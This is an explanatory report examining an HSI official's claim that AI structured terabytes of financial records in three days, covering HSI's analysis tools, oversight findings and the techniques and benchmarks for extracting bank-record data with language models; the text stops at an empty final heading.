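# The claim that AI saves US Homeland Security investigators months of financial analysis

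## What Peter Hatch said in November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Peter Hatch, a senior official at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), told a conference in Washington, D.C., that artificial intelligence had organised the financial records from one investigation in three days. A member of his staff estimated that the same work would have taken three months without AI. HSI is the criminal investigation arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its agents trace money in cases ranging from drug smuggling to fraud.

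The story comes from MeriTalk, a trade publication that covers government technology. It said HSI had investigated a famous person, whom it did not name, and obtained terabytes of financial information. Hatch's team told him they had used AI to "structure" the material, meaning to sort it into fields that software can search and add up. He asked how long that took, and they said three days. When he asked how long it would have taken before AI, one person said three months. The boss came in and said the job would have been so difficult that they would not have tried.

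Those two answers describe different benefits. Going from three months to three days would cut the calendar time roughly thirtyfold. If the boss was right, HSI saved no time in this case, because it spent three days on an analysis it would otherwise have skipped, and the benefit was whatever it learned. Both answers are guesses, since nobody did the work by hand.

The AI let the team structure the records and then map some of the transactions, which staff "could later manually verify". MeriTalk did not report how long the checking took, how many transactions staff checked, or whether the three days covered the mapping as well as the sorting.

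Hatch also described what HSI needs from any such tool, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*. He said an investigative agency works differently from Customs and Border Protection or the Coast Guard, which have special authorities that do not need probable cause (the level of suspicion the law requires for an arrest or a search warrant). HSI's work is subject to discovery, in which prosecutors must give certain evidence and records to the defence. Discovery covers emails and notes, as well as what staff typed into an AI system and the system's output. Investigators who use AI to build a case must document it in their reports. Before HSI acquires a tool, it considers whether staff can audit the output and open the source documents behind it. Hatch said that at every step, "we have to know and validate that it was correct."

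That is a stricter standard than the one in the anecdote. Staff who check a finished map of transactions may not have checked the steps that produced it. If the software missed a payment on a scanned page, the payment will not be on the map to verify. Hatch may well have meant that his team did both kinds of checking, but neither outlet reported whether it did.

Both outlets carried one remark, in slightly different words: AI makes a good agent faster, but it does not make a bad one good. Hatch wants the speed because smuggling organisations adapt quickly and pick up every new tool on the market, so a slow investigator ends up facing a new problem. He said one of the most useful applications is identity resolution, which means deciding which records refer to the same person, company or account. HSI now holds travel forms, social media posts and much other public information, and he compared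 the task to finding a hundred needles in a haystack and knowing which is the right one.

### Hatch's office and its place in ICE

Hatch is principal assistant director in HSI's Office of Intelligence, where he leads more than 1,200 intelligence professionals. Before that he spent more than 30 years in the Coast Guard. ICE says his office analyses criminals and their networks so that investigators can identify, prioritise and dismantle them. Hatch said in court in July 2025 that, most of the time, a special agent asks an analyst to find out more about an individual. *The Pipeline From Zionist Lists To ICE Arrests, Revealed*, an opinionated piece in the newsletter Forever Wars, quotes that statement from the transcript and dates his arrival at HSI to 2019.

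Hatch gave that testimony in a lawsuit over the Trump administration's attempts to deport pro-Palestinian students and scholars. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, he testified that ICE assembled a "Tiger Team" in early 2025. The team compiled more than 100 reports from a list of 5,000 people on Canary Mission, a website that names pro-Palestinian activists. The reports went to HSI's national security staff and then to the State Department. The office's analysis therefore does not always reach a criminal court, where a defence lawyer could ask how the analysts arrived at it.

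HSI and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) carry out most of ICE's operations. ERO finds, detains and deports people who have broken immigration law, which is largely a civil process. HSI builds criminal cases with prosecutors. In its account of the two branches, ICE says that HSI investigates crimes including money laundering, drug and people smuggling, child exploitation, illegal weapons exports, cybercrime and trade fraud, and that its agents execute criminal search warrants and seize criminal proceeds. HSI has more than 10,400 employees, including more than 7,100 special agents, across the United States and 53 other countries, according to Roll Call's *Homeland Security investigative unit in spotlight in Omar probe* (2026). A law that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave HSI $7.45 billion, meant to last three years.

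In practice the two branches overlap. Senator Chris Murphy, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds DHS, told reporters in March 2026 that the immigration crackdown was happening at HSI too. HSI gave immigration enforcement priority over fentanyl investigations from fiscal 2025, and an inspector general has since found that the hours it spent on countering fentanyl fell by more than 250,000, or about 31%, in a year, as FedScoop's *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* reported. A tool that speeds up financial analysis at HSI may therefore serve immigration cases as well as cases against the drug cartels and smuggling organisations that Hatch talked about on stage.

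### A contractor's conference

Hatch spoke at GDIT Emerge: Protect the Homeland, a half-day event at a Washington hotel. The host, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), is a unit of the defence company General Dynamics and supplies technology to federal agencies. In May 2026 GDIT (2026) announced an agreement with the investment firm NightDragon to speed up the government's adoption of new security technology, including AI. GDIT also has its own AI data-analysis platform, DOGMA, which it advertises for uses including border security, according to ExecutiveBiz's *GDIT Launches DOGMA AI Platform for Governmentwide Use*. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop linked any GDIT product to Hatch's case.

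MeriTalk, which published the three-day story, was a partner in the event where Hatch told it. GDIT's web page for the event listed MeriTalk alongside Amazon Web Services and the Homeland Security & Defense Forum, and gave a MeriTalk email address for enquiries. MeriTalk had also run a preview, *GDIT Event to Explore Cyber Threats, Drone Security, and Homeland Preparedness*, which listed Hatch among the confirmed speakers. The partnership is no reason to think MeriTalk misquoted him, but it may explain why its article contains no difficult questions. FedScoop, which was not a listed partner, reported the remarks on auditing but not the anecdote, so MeriTalk is the only source for the anecdote.

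No recording has turned up that would settle exactly what Hatch said. GDIT did not offer online attendance, and on 26 November its events page still listed the conference under "upcoming", with no video or summary of the talks.

Part of Hatch's speech was a request to the vendors in the room. He wanted help with "building a typology into a workflow", a typology being a described pattern of criminal finance, such as many small deposits followed by one transfer abroad. He wanted the result to be auditable, to cite its source material, and to keep humans in the loop, so that a person reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. (He also said that HSI's goal was to make proper use of the tools already available, not to buy more of them, which sits a little oddly with the request.)

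A week later, on 19 November, his office published a notice asking companies about supplying up to 1,500 contract analysts at about 29 locations over five years. Biometric Update's *ICE considers 1,500 contractor analysts for biometric intelligence and agentic AI* reported that some of these analysts could build and run AI workflows across financial records, communications and other data. Under conditions similar to those Hatch described, the AI's findings would have to remain traceable to authorised sources, and qualified people would have to review them before operational use. ICE has not committed to awarding a contract. The notice is evidence that Hatch's talk of auditing reflects what HSI intends to ask of suppliers, but it doesn't show what his team did with the famous person's records.

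Most of the information needed to judge the claim about that case is missing. Neither outlet named the tool or its underlying model, or gave an error rate, a transaction count, or the hours staff worked during the three days and afterwards. The outcome is also unknown, including whether prosecutors charged anyone or a court saw the transaction map. HSI has not published any of these details.

### How investigators obtain financial records

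How HSI came by the terabytes is also unreported, but federal agents have a handful of usual routes, and each one yields different material.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to send the government some information without being asked. They file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more cash than a set threshold, long fixed at $10,000, and a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like possible crime. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database investigators can search. Splitting cash deposits to stay below the threshold is itself a crime, which lawyers call "structuring", a term unrelated to structuring data. Investigators never look at many of the cash reports. Fortune (2025) noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended reducing the number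 that law enforcement does not use, for instance by raising the threshold.

Agents can also query banks under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and security law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. An agency sends names through FinCEN to financial institutions across the country, which must search their records and report any match. The agency needs no search warrant for this request, but a match is only a lead, and agents need a further legal order to get the account records. FinCEN's *Compilation of Award Recipient & Nominated Cases* (2024) describes a Drug Enforcement Administration investigation of a global crime syndicate, with HSI assisting, that made heavy use of both the bank reports and section 314(a). Talking Points Memo reported on emails in which HSI agents used the provision to canvass banks for an investigation whose target is unclear.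 The emails became public because DHS had to produce them in discovery during the prosecution of an alleged "Antifa" cell in Minneapolis.

Investigators usually get bank records with a subpoena, a formal demand for documents. In federal criminal cases, prosecutors commonly issue one in the name of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides on charges. They do not have to show probable cause first. The bank responds with statements, cheque images, wire-transfer records and account-opening forms, which can include a great deal of innocent activity. In *The Most Dangerous Feds You've Never Heard Of*, a newsletter piece openly hostile to HSI, Klippenstein (2026) reported that agents looking for terrorist financing subpoenaed years of bank records from the labour union SEIU and found strike supplies, retiree dues and dental benefits.

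Money-transfer companies hold similar records on people who may have no bank account. The Intercept (2025) described an HSI agent who traced a man through 11 remittances he had sent. The man's only charge was re-entering the country after deportation.

With a search warrant, agents collect the material themselves. A judge who finds probable cause can authorise them to take phones, computers and paper ledgers from a home or office. Financial records on the devices are mixed in with everything else.

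The terabytes in Hatch's story suggest that the data included more than bank statements. If a scanned page takes up 100 kilobytes, one terabyte holds ten million pages, far more than most people's bank accounts generate. Copies of seized computers, or the files of a group of companies, could more easily reach that size. This is only a rough calculation, and Hatch may have used "terabytes" loosely, but the size matters to the three-month estimate because no team reads tens of millions of pages in three months.

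### From documents to structured data

Records from these sources have no common format, because each bank designs its records for its own customers and accounts, not for an investigator who wants to combine them with another bank's. One bank sends a spreadsheet, another a PDF, a third a scan of a photocopy. A company's name appears in full in one file and is cut to twelve characters in the next. The payee on a cheque may appear only as handwriting in an image. A transfer between two accounts appears twice, once in each bank's records, often under different reference numbers and sometimes on different days.

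Structured data is information in defined fields, such as date, amount, payer and payee. Suppose a scanned bank statement contains the line "03/04 WIRE OUT ACME HLDGS 48,500.00". A person or a program structures it by turning it into a table row with the date, the amount of $48,500, the account holder as payer, Acme Holdings as payee and, if the work is to be auditable, the page it came from. This takes some judgement, since 03/04 is 4 March on an American statement and 3 April on most European ones. Once the lines from every account are in the same table, software can total the payments to Acme in a second. Without a program to structure the data, an analyst has to copy out and tidy the lines one at a time, which Hatch's team said took three days.

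A large language model, the type of AI behind current chatbots, can do this. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and in the process it becomes able to read, extract, summarise and write. Given the statement line and an instruction to return the date, amount, payer and payee, it can usually do so even when the bank's layout is new to it, whereas older extraction software often needs a template for each layout. But because the model works by predicting text, it composes its answer instead of copying it, so it can return a plausible figure that appears nowhere in the records.

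ICE already uses commercial large language models to review and categorise incoming tips, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported from the department's public inventory of its AI uses. It is not known whether Hatch's team used one. "AI" can also mean older text-recognition and matching software, and HSI has in-house tools that could have done part of the job. One is Athena, a suite that staff use to clean up and standardise data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Shawn Fallah Wants HSI Agents Freed for Judgment Calls* (2026).

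## The software HSI uses to analyse case data

No published source names the software that organised the famous person's records in three days. DHS and its inspector general have published much about HSI's other tools, most of it about RAVEn (Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment), which HSI is now shutting down. RAVEn was HSI's attempt to put its data and analysis software on a single platform. It had many of the auditing features that Hatch now asks vendors for, but agents made little use of the platform.

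DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment* (2020) gives the fullest description of the software. Federal agencies publish these assessments to explain what personal information a system holds and how they plan to limit the risks. DHS later added entries for new tools, and the June 2025 version has nine. The assessment records ICE's plans for the repository (RAVEn) but contains no test results, and several of the tools may have worked less well than described or reached agents late.

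### What RAVEn held

HSI's field offices and special units used to develop or buy their own analysis tools, so HSI paid several times for the same thing. HSI set up an Innovation Lab to centralise the work, and the lab built RAVEn, a cloud platform whose many tools share one store of data. HSI's case files stayed in a separate system, Investigative Case Management (ICM). If an analyst found something useful in RAVEn, someone had to enter it in ICM by hand.

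Under the plan, RAVEn would take in a daily update of the reports that banks file with FinCEN, including the customer's name, account, occupation and passport number and the amount and type of each transaction. It could also query the Transaction Record Analysis Center, a state-run database of payments made through money-transfer companies, cheque cashers and similar businesses. These queries would use date ranges or transaction types instead of names, and RAVEn would keep the results for as long as they were relevant to the case. DHS acknowledged that customers may not know that records of their transfers reach law enforcement, a privacy risk it had not reduced.

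Other feeds covered HSI's own case files, arrest records, immigration bonds and telephone records (who called whom and when, but not what they said). HSI also arranged to receive data on companies that had applied for pandemic relief loans, so it could look for fraud. DHS argued in the assessment that the more information a tool took in, the lower the risk of error or bias in its machine-learning models. More data can help software learn a rare pattern, but it does not correct a mistake that runs through all the records, and every extra database adds more people with similar names whom the software could confuse.

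Agents manually uploaded records they had obtained for a single case, such as subpoenaed bank statements. They described the source, gave the date of retrieval and attached a case number if there was one. The files then waited in a queue until a supervisor approved them. The agent and the supervisor, not the Innovation Lab, were responsible for the accuracy of uploaded evidence.

RAVEn also had tools for searching seized phones and email accounts, which can contain bank details and payment records. HSI loaded the entire contents of a device or account because the volume made it impractical to look through them any other way. The software then displayed only what matched a search. The most recent part of the assessment covers Hatch's own office, whose analysts search a commercial database of airline tickets by passenger name or credit card number for investigations that include financial crime.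 The database holds more than a billion records covering 39 months of past and future travel, but omits tickets bought directly from an airline.

### How RAVEn read documents and linked people

RAVEn had an optical character recognition (OCR) tool that turned scans of paper records into searchable text. It worked only on typed forms with fixed boxes, and the Innovation Lab had to customise it for each type of form. The software divided the image into lines, words and then single characters, and compared each character with labelled examples to predict which letter or digit it was. If it could not identify a character, it prompted the user to check. It could still misread characters, and DHS gave the example of a lowercase "l" read as the number 1. A person therefore had to compare every entry with the scan before RAVEn would save the result.

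The only form that DHS listed for the tool was the I-9, on which employers record that a new employee is allowed to work in the United States. Bank records are much harder to read because their layouts vary. The tool also could not read handwriting on cheques, though the lab hoped to add that later.

The manual check would also rule out a three-day turnaround on terabytes of scans. A terabyte could hold ten million scanned pages, and at one minute per page, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to check them. So if Hatch's team did finish in three days, either most of the records were already electronic, or staff accepted most of the software's reading without comparing it line by line with the originals. Much of the data may also have been material that nobody needed to read.

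The lab trained a language-processing tool to pick out people, businesses, vehicles, phone numbers and addresses in ordinary prose and work out how they were connected. DHS's example was a man who appears as someone's father in one report, a point of contact in another and a business owner in a third. An agent reading any one of the reports would have no reason to connect him with the other two. DHS said the tool worked on HSI's reports of investigation and on the form that officers fill in about people they believe to be deportable, neither of which is a financial record.

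The lab's test of this tool may overstate its accuracy. Staff marked up reports by hand, trained the software on some of them and set others aside for testing. When the software's answers on the test reports did not match the hand-marked ones, staff adjusted it and tested it again until they did. After enough rounds, the software may fit those reports better than it fits new ones. The usual remedy is to keep a further set of reports unused until the end, but the assessment does not mention one, and it gives no pass mark or score.

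Analysts were meant to bring all of this together in CORE (Collaborate, Organize, Research, Explore), RAVEn's main search and charting tool. An analyst typed a query into a search bar and dragged the useful results onto a shared workspace called a canvas. They could add outside material, such as subpoenaed records, and display everything as a network chart, a timeline or a map. CORE also had a chat function, partly so that two offices could find out if they were investigating the same person.

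Before data reached CORE, automated programs put it into a common format, removed duplicates and matched records that belonged to the same person, a step called identity resolution. DHS did not explain how the programs made these matches. An analyst would most want this step explained, because a wrong match puts one person's payments on another person's chart, where they look the same as the correct ones.

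### What RAVEn recorded about its own use

The Innovation Lab designed RAVEn so that others could check what had gone into an analysis and who had done it. When a file arrived, the system calculated a cryptographic hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file. RAVEn checked the file against this code each time a tool analysed it. CORE showed the source of every item and linked the item to the original record. Logs recorded each search, each record that a user viewed, extracted or printed, and every addition, change and deletion, with the time and the user's name. Another agent or analyst had to review an analysis before anyone entered it in the case system as a lead.

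That list includes much of what Hatch asked vendors for in November 2026, including source links and human review. It does not cover everything a court might ask about. For example, a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since it was uploaded, but not whether the software read a payment of $48,500 as $43,500.

DHS explained that RAVEn would also update an analysis, such as a chart, as soon as the underlying data changed. It would delete the analysis if the source records were deleted, unless someone had marked it as part of a case. HSI keeps marked items for 20 years after the case closes. Live updating gives investigators current information, but it makes it harder for a defence lawyer to see an earlier chart that an agent relied on. Unless the agent had exported a copy, someone would have to reconstruct it from the logs.

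### What the inspector general found

In August 2026 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, published a report on HSI's efforts against fentanyl. RAVEn was the main technology it criticised. According to FedScoop, DHS had spent more than $150 million on the platform and deployed it in November 2022, and HSI began decommissioning it three years later.

Users told the auditors that RAVEn often crashed, took a lot of manual effort to search and did not generate leads. They also said it failed to make connections to criminal networks, one of the main things it was built to do. One officer called it "atrocious", and another said it got in the way of drug investigations. Few people used it, and agents and analysts went back to doing by hand some of the work that the previous system had automated.

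That last finding bears directly on Hatch's claim, because HSI built RAVEn to reduce manual work and for some investigators it created more of it. Low use also undermines the audit features. If an analyst gives up on RAVEn and uses a spreadsheet instead, RAVEn's hashes, source links and search logs do not cover that work.

HSI officials put part of the blame on priorities set by the agency's leadership, which they told the auditors had delayed some tools. One ICE official said that the agency's heavy focus on other programmes had made it hard to deliver RAVEn's tools on schedule. The inspector general was looking at fentanyl investigations, so people working on fraud or money laundering may have had a better experience with RAVEn, though crashes and clumsy searching would have affected them too.

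FedScoop reported HSI's estimate that continuing to operate RAVEn will cost more than $31 million, and that a vendor-built analysis system to replace it will cost a further $39 million. Added to the earlier figures, these bring the total to more than $220 million if none of the figures overlap.

The inspector general recommended that HSI create a process to check, before deploying a tool, that it does what agents need. DHS had said in its privacy assessment that the Innovation Lab tests each tool for accuracy and effectiveness before release, but software can give accurate answers in a test and still be of no use to an agent building a case. ICE accepted this recommendation and three others, on staffing, money for buying information and evidence, and coordination with Customs and Border Protection. It expects to have the review process in place by 30 June 2027.

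Claire Trickler-McNulty, a former ICE official, told FedScoop that changing computer systems at ICE and DHS had long been slow and difficult. She said she did not know the details of HSI's current technology, but she said buying new tools that do not meet agents' and analysts' needs was a chronic problem.

### Athena and the systems that come next

In September 2026, the month after the inspector general's report, HSI released a new AI assistant without waiting for the review process. The assistant works inside the chat function of Athena, HSI's in-house suite for cleaning up data. It can draft documents, organise case files, show users how to use a tool and analyse files they upload.

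These details come from an ExecutiveGov (2026) interview with Shawn Fallah, a supervisory special agent and acting unit chief at HSI, to promote a conference where he was about to speak. Fallah said HSI built Athena with national laboratories and federally funded research centres, and shaped it with feedback from the field. Staff also use it to search datasets, map communication networks and share findings. He credited it with more seizures and arrests, but he was describing his own agency's product, and no outside evaluation of Athena has been published.

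Athena could plausibly be the tool in Hatch's story, since much of what his team said AI had done was clean up and standardise data. Nobody has publicly linked the two, however, and the AI assistant may not be able to process terabytes of data on its own. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a developer has to write a program that feeds it documents in batches and collects the answers in a table. Fallah did not say whether the assistant can do this or only handles a few files at a time.

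HSI is also releasing Investigative Analytics, a cloud-based system that the government owns and the Innovation Lab uses. According to ExecutiveGov, agents and analysts can upload and analyse their own data, search across databases, find connections they would otherwise miss, and decide which targets to pursue first. HSI wanted similar functions from RAVEn. Investigative Analytics could be the $39 million replacement, since a vendor can build a system that the government then owns, but neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop links the two.

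A new version of the case management system, ICM 2.0, is due in summer 2027. It is a "low-code" platform, which means staff can change how it works largely by rearranging ready-made parts instead of writing software. Fallah said agents would be able to alter a workflow in days, without waiting for a long development cycle. Hatch wants to build typologies into workflows, and this could help. Investigators who notice a new way of moving money could add a step to look for it while it is still in use. The same flexibility would make auditing harder, because HSI would need to know which version of a workflow had produced a given result.

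Fallah seems to have learned from tools like RAVEn that technology does not last if field agents do not want it. HSI is recruiting "superusers" across its 29 main field offices to test early versions, help colleagues and report problems to the developers. These users might catch a tool that crashes or takes too long to search, but they are less likely to notice when one that runs smoothly gets some of the payments wrong.

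He was most enthusiastic about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that others can run it on their own computers. He said these models are now good enough to run on secure local servers for HSI's most sensitive cases. He gave the example of child sexual abuse material, where software converts each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and investigators compare the lists to link new images to victims they have already identified. With a local model, the images can stay on HSI's own systems.

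The same reasoning could apply to bank records. A local model is also better for evidence because HSI could keep the exact version it used and run it again if a defence lawyer questioned the result, whereas a cloud provider may update or withdraw its model. However, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones in capability. Fallah spoke mainly about what such models will make possible and did not say which ones, if any, HSI has installed.

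### HSI's entries in the AI inventory

DHS must publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. The 2025 edition, published in January 2026, contained 238 entries, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop counted nearly a dozen that HSI had deployed and around five more that it was still developing or acquiring.

The deployed uses include summarising and sorting tips, classifying photographs and other media evidence, and automatically redacting audio and video for investigations or court proceedings. The uses in preparation include generating leads, analysing translated text, reviewing digital records and piecing together fragmented maritime data. Reviewing digital records sounds closest to Hatch's case, although none of FedScoop's examples specifically concerns bank records.

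HSI's interest in this kind of software predates the current inventory. Email Analytics, one of the tools in the RAVEn assessment, looked for signs of crime in large volumes of email, video and audio, according to an earlier inventory entry described by Immigration Impact, a website about immigration policy. In 2024 DHS announced a pilot in which HSI would use a large language model, built with open-source technology, to help investigators search and summarise material faster. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* put the total cost of that pilot and two others elsewhere in the department at about $5 million.

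People send tips about suspected crimes to ICE through a web form, and staff used to read and categorise each one without AI. According to DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a system from the data-analysis company Palantir began on 2 May 2025 to add a short English summary to each tip, whatever language it was written in. The system also suggests a case category, which the model must choose from a list written by HSI. Staff can then find urgent tips first and get the gist before reading the details.

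The fixed list is sensible because it stops the model from making up a category that HSI does not use, though the model may still put a tip in the wrong one. The summary is riskier because the model writes it freely and could leave out an important detail or get one wrong. Analysts still have the original tip, and if it is in a foreign language they can click a button to translate the fuller account into English. But they may not do so if the summary looks unimportant, and a badly categorised tip may wait a long time before anyone opens it.

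DHS disclosed that the commercial language models had no extra training on agency data, and that the system handles personal information. It did not name the models or give an error rate, so an outsider could not judge how often the summaries are right, even from this fairly detailed entry.

A tool's absence from the inventory does not prove that HSI isn't using it. The 2025 edition came out months before HSI released the Athena assistant, so it could not have recorded that release. Past editions were also unreliable. FedScoop noted that the Government Accountability Office once found most agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate. It also noted that the DHS inventory did not mention Palantir until the 2025 edition, although the company had long been thought a familiar supplier to the department.

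The closest published match to the technique used in the financial work is a tool belonging to ERO, ICE's deportation branch. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a generative AI tool from Palantir that finds addresses in criminal records and warrants, where they are often hard to read, and puts them into a usable form. Extracting an address from a warrant is much like extracting a payment from a scanned statement, so ICE had software doing this kind of work by January 2026. A bank statement is harder, though, because it can have dozens of payments on a page.

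## Turning financial records into structured data

HSI's method is not public, but banks, accountants and law firms do similar work. The work begins with many files and ends with a database with one row per payment. AI changes some of the steps in between far more than others.

### From files to database rows

Investigators start by copying the files and calculating a hash for each one, as RAVEn did, to detect any later change. They store the originals and work on the copies. AI can save little time at this stage, since an ordinary hard drive can read a terabyte in about two hours. Identical files have identical hashes, so software can also use the hashes to set aside duplicate statements before anyone pays to read them.

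The next step is to sort the files by type. A seized laptop may hold bank statements, invoices, tax returns and thousands of personal photographs. Older software sorts documents by file name or by phrases such as "beginning balance", which someone has to specify in advance for every language. A language model can classify a document from its first page using a list of document types, and it can recognise a Portuguese credit card statement without a rule for one. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss, because a statement filed under "other" never reaches the later steps and so produces no odd-looking row in the data.

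A statement downloaded from a bank's website usually contains its own text, which software can copy directly. A scan is a picture, so software has to recognize the text in it. Traditional text recognition, like the tool in RAVEn, identifies each character by its shape. A vision-language model (a language model that takes in images as well as text) also uses the surrounding words, so it can often read smudged text, but it may change a word that was intentionally unusual.

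*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on single-page documents after changing about 5% of the characters. When the middle letters of some English words were scrambled, the two traditional programs and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the ordinary spelling, but Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27% of the scrambled words and olmOCR-2 for 59%. Some models also made up to seven times as many errors on unaltered words. Most of the systems were small, and Gemini's result suggests the fault is avoidable. Correcting misspellings is a problem for payee names because fraudsters sometimes choose a company name almost identical to a famous one. If a payment went to "Mircosoft Consulting", a system that corrected the spelling may remove the most useful detail on the page.

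The software then has to find the tables and work out which row and column each figure belongs to. Older programs look for ruled lines and gaps, or follow a template that gives the position of each column. They can fail without warning. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions stored as ruled tables in PDF files, describes 942 cases in which the program could not read the cell with the item number. A simple program would then merge two neighbouring questions. In a bank statement, the same fault would merge two payments. A language model can also use the meaning of the headings, but it too can read every figure correctly and still put some in the wrong column, for example by recording a debit as a credit.

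Once it has the rows, the software can pull out the date, amount, payer, payee and reference number of each payment. A developer can build a template that records where each of these appears on one bank's page. To use a language model instead, the developer writes a schema, which lists the wanted fields with a plain description of each, and uses it for every bank. A statement line seldom names both parties. On a debit, the payer is the account holder, whose name may appear only at the top of the first page, so the software has to copy it into every row.

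Dates and currencies then need a common format. A language model can infer that a London bank puts the day before the month, but a simple rule is often enough. If 03/25 appears anywhere in the statement, the month comes first. For currencies, ordinary code can look up the day's exchange rate and convert the amount the same way each time. The database should keep the original figure beside the converted one, because a witness can point to the original on the page.

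Duplicate rows can be hard to tell from real repeat transactions. Two rows with the same account, date, amount and reference number probably come from two copies of one statement, but two identical purchases at a petrol station on one day may both be real. The running balance can settle the question, since two real purchases reduce it twice. When a transfer appears in two banks' records, linking the rows is better than deleting one, because each record supports the other. A language model can suggest likely pairs when the descriptions differ. Deciding whether two differently spelled payees are the same company is a separate, later step.

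Finally, the software loads each row into the database with a pointer to its source: the file's hash, the page number and, ideally, the position on the page. Traditional text recognition produces the position automatically, but a language model often returns only the value. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, July 2026) found that none of the general-purpose models tested returned source locations by default. On a combined score, the best specialised product gave a correct value with the correct page 85% of the time, but with the correct spot on the page only 46% of the time. A developer can get the page number by sending the model one page at a time and recording which page it was, but an analyst would still have to search that page for the payment.

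### Why there is less to set up

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation covers 15 banks, and each has four layouts, for current accounts, credit cards, cheques and wire transfers. A developer who needs half a day to build and test a template for each layout would spend six weeks on all 60 before the analysis could start. Any bank that redesigned its statements during the period would need a second set. With a language model, the developer writes one schema and spends perhaps a day or two on trials. Template work of this kind could account for a good part of a three-month estimate.

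Templates can still outperform language models when the layouts are known and the text is clean. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on about 110 real statements from six Malaysian banks. Its templates scored 98.1% on transaction tables, measured by how closely the extracted text matched the correct text. The best combination of text recognition and a language model, which used GPT-5 mini, scored 96.9%. The templates took about a tenth of a second per statement on a laptop and cost nothing to run, while several of the language model combinations took between 5 and 12 seconds. The models are now old, but templates would probably still be faster and cheaper than newer ones. Templates make sense for a lender that sees the same six banks every day, but less so for an investigator, who may never see the same mix of banks again.

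Hand-written rules did much worse on pictures of cheques. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made synthetic cheque images and tested how well 11 systems could extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 of them. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a system returns wrong values or misses right ones; a perfect score is 1. Rules applied to text-recognition output scored 0.395, and GPT-5 scored 0.928. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, scored highest, at 0.985, after further training on about 3,000 example cheques.

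That extra training is a form of set-up, and it can go wrong just as a template can. Every cheque in the training set had a date in 2024. When Patel and colleagues gave a smaller version of the trained model 400 Indian-style cheques, it returned the date 06/05/2024 for all of them. A person would quickly notice the repeated date in a table, but might miss the error if it affected only a few cheques from one unfamiliar bank.

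Layout still matters even without templates. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 19 combinations of settings on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model long since replaced. The settings made a difference of at most about a third of one field on a 60-field invoice. The invoice's design mattered much more. So an investigator who gets good results from a model on one bank's statements can't assume it will do as well on another's.

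Skipping the set-up also has a drawback, because a language model can process a bank's records without anyone having looked at them. A developer who builds a template has to look closely at that bank's pages, and so learns, for example, that the bank prints refunds in brackets or puts fees in a separate table.

### Reading every page or writing a program

A language model can read every page and extract the rows itself, or it can read a few samples and write an ordinary program that extracts the rest.

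Having a model read every page works best for varied records because the model can adjust to each page, but the cost rises with the number of pages. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured about 6.5 cents per page for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.7 cents for a low-effort setting of Gemini 4 Argon. At those rates, reading the ten million scanned pages that could fit in a terabyte would cost about $650,000 or $270,000. The results can also vary between runs. *TEN* (2025) shows a model producing two different tables from identical input, which would be awkward for an agency that has to explain its figures in court.

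*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes the alternative and applies it to investment holdings in bank statements, among other data. For a spreadsheet, the system sends the model a description of the columns, with a few example values, instead of the rows. For documents that share a layout, such as one bank's monthly statements, it sends the structure of a sample. The model writes a program that runs on the organisation's own computers and can process next month's file without using the model again. The program gives the same answer for the same file every time, and anyone who can read code can see what it does. Sensitive records can largely stay within the organisation, although the description may include a few real names or amounts.

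However, the program cannot interpret the records it processes. A check in the system stops the program if a bank renames a column, but it doesn't catch the error if the bank starts reporting amounts in thousands of dollars under the same heading, and every figure is then wrong. The program also needs text as input, so someone still has to run text recognition or a vision model on the scans.

How well a model writes such programs depends heavily on the samples. *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six collections, including company filings, US Treasury bulletins and court opinions. A frontier model that read each document in full gave answers that were 89.5% accurate, at a cost of 32 cents per document. When an agent running GPT-5.4 wrote rules for finding the relevant passage, and a model then read only that passage, the cost fell to 1.6 cents but accuracy dropped to 73.9%.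 The rules fitted the few samples too closely and missed the answer in documents that were arranged differently.

Their own system, Scout, did better by choosing samples that differed from one another, writing many rules, and keeping the ones that worked on the most documents for the least cost. If the chosen rules fail to find the answer, Scout goes back to the full set. Average accuracy was 89.8%, at about half a cent per document, but accuracy on company filings fell from 98.6% to 94.3%. Lin and colleagues were looking for particular facts in each document, such as a company's total revenue, whereas an investigator wants every payment.

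Using both designs would make sense for a mixed collection. If one bank supplied 4,000 statements in the same format, a program could read them all, and a model could read the 200 pages from everyone else. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already work somewhat like this. They are language models that can open files, write and run programs, and revise their work. They were much better than single-pass models at avoiding the most common kind of failure in long financial records.

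### Long tables and missing rows

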